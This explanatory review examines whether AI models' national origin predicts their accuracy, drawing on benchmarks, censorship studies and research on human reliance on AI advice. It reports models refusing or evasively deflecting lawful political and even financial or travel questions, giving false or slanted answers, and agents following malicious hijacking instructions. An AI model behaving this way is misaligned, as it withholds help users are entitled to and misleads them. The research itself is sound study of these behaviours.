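| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
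|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Fixing faults in software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Rewriting a program in another programming language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Computer security puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |

GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by three to seven points on the first three tests and by 33 to 39 on the others. CAISI combined all nine tests into one capability score for each model. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. A model that leads by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 about 76 per cent and GPT-5.4 mini about 43 per cent.

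The difference in accuracy between OpenAI's two models is larger than the difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model. Someone who knows only that an assistant is American therefore can't tell whether it is more or less accurate than DeepSeek's.

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek estimated its own lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek reported results on tests it had selected, while CAISI included some non-public tests, whose answers are unlikely to have been in a model's training data.

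CAISI's estimate is probably the better one. For the 2026 evaluation, CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions. CAISI is hardly neutral, though. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

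The gap may also be closing. In July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025.

A model's country of origin barely predicts its accuracy on general knowledge. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it compared seven American and Chinese models on a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. All seven scored between 85.5 and 90.2 per cent, and an American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, scored lowest. Scores differed much more between versions from the same developer. DeepSeek's R1 solved 25 per cent of the software tasks, while its later V3.1 solved 55 per cent, only eight points behind GPT-5.

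At least in 2025, a model's country of origin predicted its security better than its ability. CAISI found that agents (assistants that carry out tasks on their own) running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them. Chinese models also differ from one another, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist such attacks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

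### Refusals and omissions about China

The pattern changes when the subject is Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions, in most cases 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from Chinese social media.

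When asked in Chinese, ChatGLM refused 10 per cent of the questions, Ernie Bot 32 per cent, DeepSeek about 36 per cent and BaiChuan 60 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. Origin is therefore a good guide to whether an assistant will refuse such questions at all, but a poor guide to how many it will refuse, because the Chinese models differed by as much as 50 percentage points.

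Origin predicted false answers less well. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's models, but two other Chinese models, ChatGLM and BaiChuan, were at about 8 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Other answers left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

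On the 30 least sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. If the Chinese models were simply worse, or knew less about politics, the gap should have stayed about the same size.

Most of these models date from 2023. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. In English, the Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests for activity in China, 24 per cent for activity in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent for activity in imaginary cities. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels.

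The Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests to help organise people, compared with 33 per cent of requests to help express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Researchers have found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which targets organising more than criticism. But the models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42 per cent of requests that only criticised the government.

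Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are especially reluctant to answer political requests in general. They compared harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, and the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests. With only eight models, that difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The claim that Chinese models censor more is well supported for questions about China but doubtful for politics as a whole.

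In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points as the American models did. The rates were low, at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. With a larger set of questions, CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. The test covers only the Party's talking points, so it can't show whether American models repeat the US government's.

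Comparing whole answers shows differences that rates don't. In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) gave the same questions to three Chinese chatbots (DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie Bot) and to ChatGPT and Claude. The Chinese chatbots all refused to say how many people died at Tiananmen Square in 1989, while ChatGPT and Claude gave a range of estimates with sources. When asked why the Chinese Communist Party suppresses dissent, Ernie Bot denied that it does. But when asked how the Party has raised living standards, ChatGPT was about as positive as the Chinese chatbots, while Claude also mentioned inequality, pollution and lost civil liberties.

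Zhang classified the tone of the answers, not their accuracy. ChatGPT and Claude were marked "negative" for describing censorship and surveillance under Xi Jinping, but a negative answer can be accurate.

Political filters also occasionally block ordinary questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that eight Chinese models refused purely financial questions 18 times in 23,736 attempts (0.08 per cent), while no other model refused any. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Refusals this rare are a minor inconvenience for analysts, who can see when they happen.

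### How a country gets into a model

Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared a public collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6 per cent of the documents matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24 per cent matched. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the material. The overall share can be higher in languages with little text online. State media make up 17.8 per cent of all web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

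To see whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 2, an American open-weight model, on scripted Chinese news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. Companies don't reveal how they train their commercial models, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

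This mechanism applies regardless of a model's country of origin, because companies in every country train on the same web. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces DeepSeek's statement that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

After this stage, developers train the model to behave as an assistant. They write guidelines on what a good answer looks like, and people or other models score answers against them. A company can use this training to teach a model to decline a subject or describe it in a certain way.

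Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, and 611 services had registered with the regulator by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least in Pan and Xu's tests, was based on a version from before the rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's university origins could also explain its low refusal rate, and Pan and Xu say their study does not establish a cause.

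### The language of the question

Asking a question in a different language can often change the answer. In Waight and colleagues' study, nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, after the answers had been translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50 per cent, which is what guessing would produce.

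*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that handle images as well as text. The models used the Chinese state's framing in 16 per cent of answers to questions in Chinese, compared with 6 per cent in English. Every model tested showed this increase, and its size hardly depended on the model's country of origin. The models refused slightly less often in Chinese.

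Language matters less for refusals. Pan and Xu found that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. Someone who asks DeepSeek in English about a jailed dissident avoids some of the slant but still risks a refusal.

Counting refusals can also understate how often models fail to help. When Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, 23 per cent of the Chinese models' answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 per cent in English. These answers were polite and mentioned official channels, but didn't help the user.

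*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, found a DeepSeek model 40 percentage points more biased in English than in Chinese. If the bias came only from Chinese training text, it should have been worse in Chinese. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek may have tuned its English answers for foreign readers, but they call this speculative.

### Slants in American models

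GPT and Claude are American, but both answer more favourably to Beijing when a user writes in Chinese. In Waight and colleagues' larger comparison, which used another model as the judge, the effect was stronger in the bigger models, at 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models reproduce phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

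The effect also appears outside China. Waight and colleagues asked GPT and Claude about 37 countries, each home to most speakers of a particular language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. A Chinese speaker who switches from DeepSeek to ChatGPT to avoid the Party's influence will avoid most of the refusals, but the answers will still be somewhat slanted in the Party's favour.

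American models are also more cautious about China than about other countries. In a test by Liu, Yu and colleagues, American models refused 23 per cent of the requests set in China and none set in a foreign democracy. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims that are critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of requests involving these claims but only 70 per cent of those involving harmless ones. That suggests it is cautious about politics in general, which can also keep a user from getting an answer.

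Developers' choices also affect the output of American products. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI admitted a change to its software had steered its chatbot Grok towards a particular political topic, and that Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users found historically inaccurate ones.

Origin does affect a model's wider political outlook. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, found that models from different regions made different moral judgements of the same political figures, and that the language of the question also changed these judgements. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *AI's Country-of-Origin Effect* gives a smaller example, comparing three assistants' answers on why America supports Ukraine. DeepSeek described the support as a way to weaken a rival without risking American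 soldiers, which sounds like Beijing's view, though it also cited well-documented Russian war crimes, which doesn't fit that view. With only one answer per assistant, the comparison can't establish a pattern.

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to the everyday values its answers reflect. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave six models an international survey about culture, in English and Chinese, with and without an instruction to answer as an American or a Chinese person would. Both DeepSeek models came closer to the average American than to the average Chinese respondent every time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, when asked in Chinese, came closest of the six to the average Chinese respondent.

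### The app and the open weights

DeepSeek is available both as an app and as open weights. A company that runs an app can add a filter that blocks some questions or answers. Pan and Xu found that certain questions made Ernie Bot suggest a new topic and then erase the conversation. Downloaded weights don't include such a filter, and a copy hosted by another company may not have one either. In the financial test, Kimi K2.6 refused nothing when the researchers reached it through a reseller. They conclude that a refusal rate reflects both the model and how it is accessed.

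A model on an American server may therefore answer more questions than the same model in its maker's app. Behavior trained into the weights is harder to remove. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. Their customers may never learn that the underlying model is Chinese. Tests of the hosted app are therefore a poor guide to how a downloaded copy will answer, and vice versa. Liu, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals in their results came from the hosting service or from the model's training.

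### Why not test the model itself?

A model's country of origin is only a proxy for its accuracy. For ordinary tasks, CAISI's scores for a specific model are far more informative.

Users are much less able to spot errors on contested subjects, where they need to know the answer already to see that a reply is wrong. Someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo has no reason to doubt a reply that calls him a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu point out that people who know a lot about Chinese politics often ask such questions to test the system, and lose little from a bad answer. People who want to learn the facts lose the most, and they can't test the answers this way.

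Users without expertise can test an assistant by copying Liu, Yu and colleagues' method and asking for the same help twice, once for Toronto and once for Shanghai. Asking the same question in two languages, or asking assistants from two countries, can also reveal a disagreement worth looking into. Agreement proves less, because the assistants may have learned from the same state media. Few people will do this for a passing question.

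Researchers' test results predict a model's accuracy better than its country of origin does, provided they cover the right model. In *InfoOps Bench*, ten of the 19 models treated claims critical of China much like any other political subject, and their origins alone would not reveal this. But companies replace their models every few months, so a published result may describe a version that nobody uses any more. A Chinese company's legal duties also apply to its next version. Origin is therefore a reasonable basis for a first guess about how accurate an untested new model will be on Chinese politics, but not on algebra.

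| Kind of question | What origin tells a user | A better guide |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, general knowledge | Almost nothing, since leading models from both countries are within a few points of each other | The model's name and version |
| Hard programming and security tasks | The strongest models are American, by about six to eight months in mid-2026, but small American models do no better than the best Chinese ones | Test scores for that model |
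| Dissidents, protests and other subjects that China censors | Chinese models are far more likely to refuse or leave things out, but differ widely in how often | An assistant from another country |
| Help with political activity in China | The most of any kind: Chinese models refused 86 per cent of requests, American ones 23 per cent | The same request about another country |
| China's leaders and institutions, asked in Chinese | Less than it seems, because American models also become more favourable to Beijing | The same question in English |
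| Politics outside China | Chinese models refused about a quarter of requests and American ones none; the evidence on slant is thin | Several assistants' answers |
| Business documents that mention Chinese politics | A refusal is possible with a Chinese model, but very rare | The service that hosts the model |
| Everyday values and customs | Little, and it can mislead: DeepSeek's survey answers were closer to Americans' | The language and instructions in the question |

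## Do users rely on an assistant's origin or on its accuracy?

An assistant's origin justifies doubting an answer only to the extent that it predicts errors on that kind of question. For example, users have more reason to doubt a Chinese assistant's account of a banned protest than its answer to an algebra problem.

### What a discount costs

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability for calculating how far new evidence should move a belief. Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her landlord must return her deposit within two weeks. She asks an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions like this one, and it answers yes.

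In 100 cases like hers, the claim would be true in 30, and the assistant would confirm 27 of those. It would also wrongly confirm 7 of the 70 false claims. Of the 34 claims it confirms, 27 are true, so she should now be 79 per cent sure that the claim is true.

Now suppose she learns that the assistant is foreign and for that reason alone assumes it is right only 60 per cent of the time. She would expect it to confirm 18 of the 30 true claims and 28 of the 70 false ones, so a confirmation would make the claim only 39 per cent likely to be true. She would still think the claim is probably false and reject correct advice.

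Random guessing would get half of such questions right, so someone who expects an assistant to get 60 per cent right has a low opinion of it. That amounts to thinking it knows one answer in five and guesses the rest.

A smaller discount might have done no harm. Because she starts out 30 per cent confident in the claim, she will end up believing it as long as she thinks the assistant is right more than 70 per cent of the time. If she had lowered her estimate of its accuracy from 90 to 75 per cent, she would have been less sure but still accepted the answer. If she had started out 50 per cent confident, even the larger discount would not have changed her decision. Discounts therefore do the most harm when an answer surprises the user, which is also when a correct answer is most useful.

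Too much trust causes the opposite error. If a domestic assistant is right 60 per cent of the time and the user thinks it is right 90 per cent of the time, she will be 79 per cent sure of a claim when she should be only 39 per cent sure.

A single accuracy figure is too crude for political subjects because a censored assistant's errors mostly favour the censor. For example, an assistant might confirm a police crackdown in 20 per cent of the cases where one happened and report one in 5 per cent of the cases where none did. A user who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a particular crackdown happened should lower that estimate only to 27 per cent after a denial, but raise it to 63 per cent after a confirmation. A user who discounts everything the assistant writes about China would miss how informative a confirmation is.

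### When the source limits the argument

Assistants usually give reasons as well as a verdict. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, used Bayes' rule to work out how the quality of an argument should combine with the reliability of whoever makes it. In their model, a listener is unsure whether the source is reliable, so the chance of hearing a report if a claim is true is a weighted average:

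P(report | claim true) = P(report | claim true, source reliable) × P(source reliable) + P(report | claim true, source unreliable) × P(source unreliable)

The listener repeats the calculation assuming the claim is false and compares the two results. The source and the content then multiply each other's effect, so good evidence adds more when it comes from a good source.

Partial trust in a source therefore also limits how far the source can change a listener's belief. If the listener thinks the source has a 60 per cent chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable source reports at random, even a report of conclusive evidence cannot raise a belief from 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

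This ceiling applies only to evidence that listeners take on trust. It may not have limited the "Chinese" assistant in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because participants could judge its arguments for themselves.

Ordinary people's judgments roughly follow the model. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 sixth-form students in South Wales how much short arguments should convince a listener. One argument claimed that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. It cited either one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read about them in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Both the evidence and the source affected the ratings, and strong evidence from a good source scored especially high. However, the students were judging what should convince someone else, which may differ from what would convince them.

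People also judge a source's reliability partly by how expected its claims are, as Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. This is sensible up to a point, since a source that keeps reporting unlikely things is probably unreliable. But someone with a mistaken belief will also trust an assistant less for correcting it. If that person already doubts the assistant because of its country, each correct but surprising answer can seem to confirm the doubt.

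### Is it reasonable to trust your own side more?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about political parties. Rini (2017) argues in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* that it is not always a fault to believe people more readily because they share your politics. As Woodard reconstructs the argument in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, a person's party reflects their values, and it can be reasonable to defer to someone who shares yours. Rini limits this to political and moral questions, on which party membership is "a reasonable proxy for epistemic peerhood", meaning a reasonable sign that someone is about as well placed as you are to judge the matter.

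Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, accepts that trusting one's own side is generally a reasonable way to form accurate beliefs. People look for competence and benevolence in a source, and members of the same group tend to share interests. Millar argues that the mistake is giving group membership more weight than it deserves when better sources are available. People who avoid this mistake have what Millar calls discernment, which means they trust the right sources on the right topics to the right extent.

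Woodard disputes the premise that party reflects values, arguing that people often take their values from their party instead. If so, your party's agreement with you is weak evidence that you are right, since you may hold the view only because the party does.

The case for trusting one's own side is weaker for countries than for parties. People can choose a party for its views, but a company's nationality is a poor guide to the values in its assistant's answers. DeepSeek's answers to a survey on culture were closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. An American might still reasonably prefer an American assistant's opinion on how far the state should monitor its citizens, but shared values are no reason to prefer its answer to a chemistry question.

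Woodard's objection also applies to countries. If a user and a domestic assistant both learned about a trade dispute from the same country's newspapers, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The better argument for trusting a Chinese assistant less concerns benevolence, because its maker has legal duties to the Chinese government that may conflict with the user's interest in a full answer. These duties affect only some subjects, so the argument supports doubt only about those subjects.

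### Two ratios

To test whether people meet this standard, researchers have to measure how they respond to both good and bad advice. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on machines that do part of a person's job, Lee and See (2004) distinguished misuse from disuse. These terms roughly match what later researchers call over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

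The simplest measure counts how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. But someone who accepts a right answer may have known it already, in which case the assistant changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for their own answer first, show them the advice, and let them change their mind. They ignore the cases in which the advice matches the first answer and calculate two ratios from the rest:

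- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A user with perfect judgment would follow all the correct advice and reject all the wrong advice, scoring 100 per cent on both measures. A user who always follows the advice would score 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second, and one who never follows it would score 0 on the first and 100 per cent on the second.

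Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews with advice from an AI system, which was wrong on half of them by design. Relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent and relative self-reliance was 71.9 per cent. The researchers concluded that people were good at resisting wrong advice.

People switched their answers in response to right advice 29.6 per cent of the time. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answers 71.9 per cent of the time and gave them up the other 28.1 per cent. They switched almost as often for wrong advice as for right advice, which suggests that they kept their right answers because they were reluctant to switch at all, not because they recognised the advice was wrong.

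When the system highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, people did a little better. They switched to right answers 39 per cent of the time and to wrong ones 31 per cent. They rated their trust in the system almost the same with the highlighting (4.40 out of 7) as without it (4.45), so a questionnaire on trust would not have shown the improvement.

Many studies still use measures that cannot distinguish good judgment from a habit of ignoring or following advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the simple count and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was how often the final decision was correct, which can rise just because people follow a mostly accurate system more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison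 and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not reliably differ between correct and incorrect advice.

### More cautious, but no better at judging

Signal detection theory separates how well users can tell right answers from wrong ones from how willing they are to accept answers. It assumes that every answer strikes the user as more or less convincing, that right answers are more convincing on average, and that the user accepts any answer above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Caution is how high the user sets the cut-off.

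Suppose people accept 80 per cent of an assistant's right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. After a label tells them that the assistant is Chinese, they accept 70 and 40 per cent. The label has made them more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To measure this ability, called sensitivity, we convert each percentage into the matching position on a bell curve and subtract the position for wrong answers from the position for right ones. Sensitivity is 0.842 − 0 ≈ 0.84 before the label and 0.524 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.78 after it.

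Whether extra caution helps depends on how often the assistant is right. In the table, users handle an answer well if they accept it when it is right or reject it when it is wrong. The last column shows a hypothetical label that makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

| | No label | Label that adds only caution | Label that improves judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 70% | 80% |
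| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.52 |
| Handled well, if the assistant is right 90% of the time | 77% | 69% | 79.5% |
| Handled well, if it is right 50% of the time | 65% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Handled well, if it is right 30% of the time | 59% | 63% | 76.5% |

In this example, caution helps only if the assistant is wrong more than half the time. Leading Chinese models are wrong far less often than that on mathematics and science, so a general warning about them would lead users to reject more correct answers than wrong ones in those subjects.

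A real experiment found the same pattern as the invented example, but with the roles reversed. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), AI models answered medical questions after seeing the opinion of a physician whose nationality varied. GPT-4o followed American physicians' correct answers 74.4 per cent of the time and Cameroonian physicians' correct answers 69.8 per cent. It also followed the Americans' wrong answers more often, 10.9 per cent of the time against 8.4. Nationality therefore changed how readily the model agreed, but its ability to spot a mistake was almost the same for both groups, with sensitivities of 1.89 for Americans and 1.90 for Cameroonians. People may behave differently.

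A country label can't show which of two answers on the same subject is right, so it can improve users' judgment only by making them more doubtful on subjects where the assistant is weak. Suppose again that the assistant is right on 90 per cent of tax questions and half of those about Chinese politics, and that a user asks 80 tax questions and 20 political ones. The assistant gets 82 right and 18 wrong. If the user rejects a random fifth of the answers, he keeps, on average, 80 per cent of the right ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. If he instead rejects all 20 political answers, he still accepts 80 answers in total, but he keeps 88 per cent of the right ones and only 44 per cent of the wrong ones.

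### Asking the like-minded about shapes

People often don't limit their doubts about a source to particular subjects. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested whether a source's politics affect how people judge its skill at a task unrelated to politics.

American participants saw coloured shapes and had to guess which ones were "blaps". There was no rule, so they were right about half the time. After each guess, they saw the guess of one of four sources, and then who had been right. Between guesses, they gave their opinions on political statements and saw the same source's opinions. The sources were programs, but the participants thought they were other participants. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80 per cent of the political statements and two on 20 per cent. In each pair, one was right about 80 per cent of the shapes and the other about 50 per cent.

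Participants then judged 120 new shapes. Before settling on each answer, they chose which of two sources to hear from. Each source was available equally often, so someone with no preference would have picked each one 25 per cent of the time.

| Source | Chosen, experiment 1 | Chosen, experiment 2 | Rated skill at shapes, experiment 1 (0–100) | Participants switched when it disagreed, experiment 1 |
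|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, right 80% of the time | 33% | 33% | 75 | 62% |
| Like-minded, right 50% of the time | 30% | 27% | 69 | 57% |
| Opposed, right 80% of the time | 24% | 23% | 63 | 58% |
| Opposed, right 50% of the time | 13% | 18% | 56 | 42% |

Both accuracy and politics mattered. In the first experiment, people chose a guesser who shared their politics more often than a skilled political opponent. The gap was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance, so the evidence that people prefer the worse source outright is weak. In both experiments, though, they rated the like-minded guesser as more skilled than the accurate opponent.

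This was a large error given that they had watched each source answer 20 shape questions. A source that is right 80 per cent of the time is 47 times as likely to get 16 of the 20 right as one that guesses. They were, however, keeping track of four sources at once.

Once people had heard from a source, politics mattered less. They switched their answer about as often for a skilled source with opposing politics (58 per cent) as for a like-minded source who was guessing (57 per cent). If the same holds for AI, an assistant's origin may affect whether people choose to use it more than whether they believe its answers. Research on animosity towards foreign goods also suggests this.

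The results apply to people who had noticed the sources' politics, because the researchers kept only participants who could reliably say which sources were more like them (97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second). These participants had also seen each source give 20 political opinions, which is much more information than a user gets from a country label.

Marks and colleagues found that politics influenced people largely by changing how skilled they thought a source was. If origin works the same way, a label alone may do little, because the Chinese label in Liu and colleagues' experiment did not change how competent people thought the assistant was. A label could do more where people expect a domestic assistant to know better, as Shen and colleagues found for content about the user's own country.

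### Do people learn how accurate an assistant is?

A user who starts with a poor opinion of a foreign assistant should revise it with experience. Suppose the tenant's estimate of 60 per cent is a loose one, worth about as much as having seen the assistant get 6 out of 10 answers right. If she then checks ten more answers and finds nine right, her estimate should rise to 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Those ten checks would be enough to undo the harm of the label, because if the assistant now confirmed a claim that she thought 30 per cent likely, she would be 56 per cent sure of it and would accept it.

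In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students 30 tricky questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

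In one experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation with an assistant. In the fifth conversation, 95 per cent adopted the assistant's answer if it had been right in all four earlier ones, 80 per cent if it had been right in half of them, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. In the next experiment, students got no feedback, and the rates were nearly the same, at 90, 88 and 89 per cent.

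Students felt least sure about the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade. A third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, 67 per cent gave in to the assistant with the perfect record and 21 per cent to the one with the worst. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

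The students with feedback had judged the assistant's record correctly, and this led two thirds of them to give up a correct answer they had been confident about. A programmer who trusts a Chinese assistant about Taiwan because its code works runs the same risk. A country label could help by reminding the programmer that Taiwan is a different subject from code.

The students could sometimes spot wrong answers without feedback. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the assistant had any record, the questions were ones on which the students felt very sure of their answers. Of those who disagreed with the assistant, 84 per cent accepted its answer when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. On the questions they felt least sure about, the assistant was as persuasive when wrong as when right. People are therefore worst at judging an answer when they know little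 about the subject, which is also when they are most likely to need another cue, such as the assistant's country.

Students' trust began high and fell only when feedback exposed errors. In a fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. A label that lowered this initial trust might help if the assistant is often wrong, but showing people which answers were wrong would be much better.

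Feedback also left students unsure why the assistant had failed. Those with the consistently wrong assistant thought it was about equally likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. The assistant's national origin might affect that judgment. An American who catches a Chinese assistant in an error may suspect propaganda, but forgive the same error in ChatGPT as a glitch. Jones and colleagues did not vary the assistant's origin, so this is a guess.

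The participants in the first three experiments were all students, and the assistant's errors were deliberate and well argued, so an ordinary assistant's mistakes may be easier or harder to notice. Still, the finding that people need feedback to learn is probably the most important one for perceived origin, because users rarely get feedback on the political subjects where origin predicts a model's behaviour.

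### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary both an AI assistant's national origin and the accuracy of its answers. Liu and colleagues varied only the origin label, while Jones and colleagues varied only accuracy. Marks and colleagues varied both accuracy and politics, and the Thai experiment on foreign and domestic products varied both quality and country, but neither study involved an assistant that answers questions.

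An experiment combining these designs could first ask participants a large set of yes-or-no questions, half on general science and half on recent Chinese politics. Researchers would then introduce one assistant under an invented name, describing it at random as American, Chinese or Canadian, or giving no country.

In the second stage, all participants would see the assistant answer 20 new science questions and learn the correct answers. The assistant would get 18 right for half of the participants and 12 right for the others. Users who judged it only by its accuracy would trust it much more after seeing 18 correct answers than after seeing 12, whatever its country label.

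The third stage would measure reliance without feedback, as in most everyday use. The assistant would disagree with each participant on 40 of their earlier answers, 20 on each subject, and would be right in half of these cases. It would also agree with them on some other questions to avoid seeming contrary. Because the assistant's performance here would be the same in every group, any difference in reliance would come from the label or the record. Researchers could calculate both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios for each subject, as well as sensitivity and caution.

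If people rely on accuracy, the better record should raise their acceptance of science answers by the same amount under every label. If they rely on origin, they should accept fewer science answers from the "Chinese" assistant whatever its record. They might also rely on both, similar to what Marks and colleagues found, and see the good record but give a "Chinese" assistant less credit for it. The gap in acceptance between the good and the poor record would then be smaller under the Chinese label.

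The political questions need a different standard, because real Chinese models withhold more on them. It would be reasonable for people to accept fewer of the "Chinese" assistant's political answers, provided they did not reject its science answers too. If acceptance fell equally on both subjects, the label would have made people more cautious without helping them judge which answers to doubt.

The experiment would need about 390 people per label to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two labels, if acceptance rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. That is nearly as many people per label as Liu and colleagues had in total.

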